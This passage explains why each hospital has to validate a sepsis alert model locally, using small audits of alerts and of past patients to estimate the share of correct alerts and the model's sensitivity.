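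A hospital cannot reuse another hospital's threshold, share of correct alerts or instructions for each department. Michigan and Emory needed very different thresholds for the same sepsis model, and an instruction to call the surgeon on duty is useless in a hospital that has no surgeon on duty at night.

A local test can still be small. If clinicians check 50 consecutive emergency alerts and find that 15 were correct, the true share is probably between 18% and 45%. That range is wide, but it rules out the 4% of the invented surgical ward. To look for missed cases, they can count how many of the past year's sepsis patients had an alert in time. If 32 of 40 did, the true sensitivity is probably between 64% and 91%. A neighbouring hospital with the same version, threshold and definition of sepsis could add its own 40 patients to narrow that range, as long as both hospitals also keep their counts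 separate.
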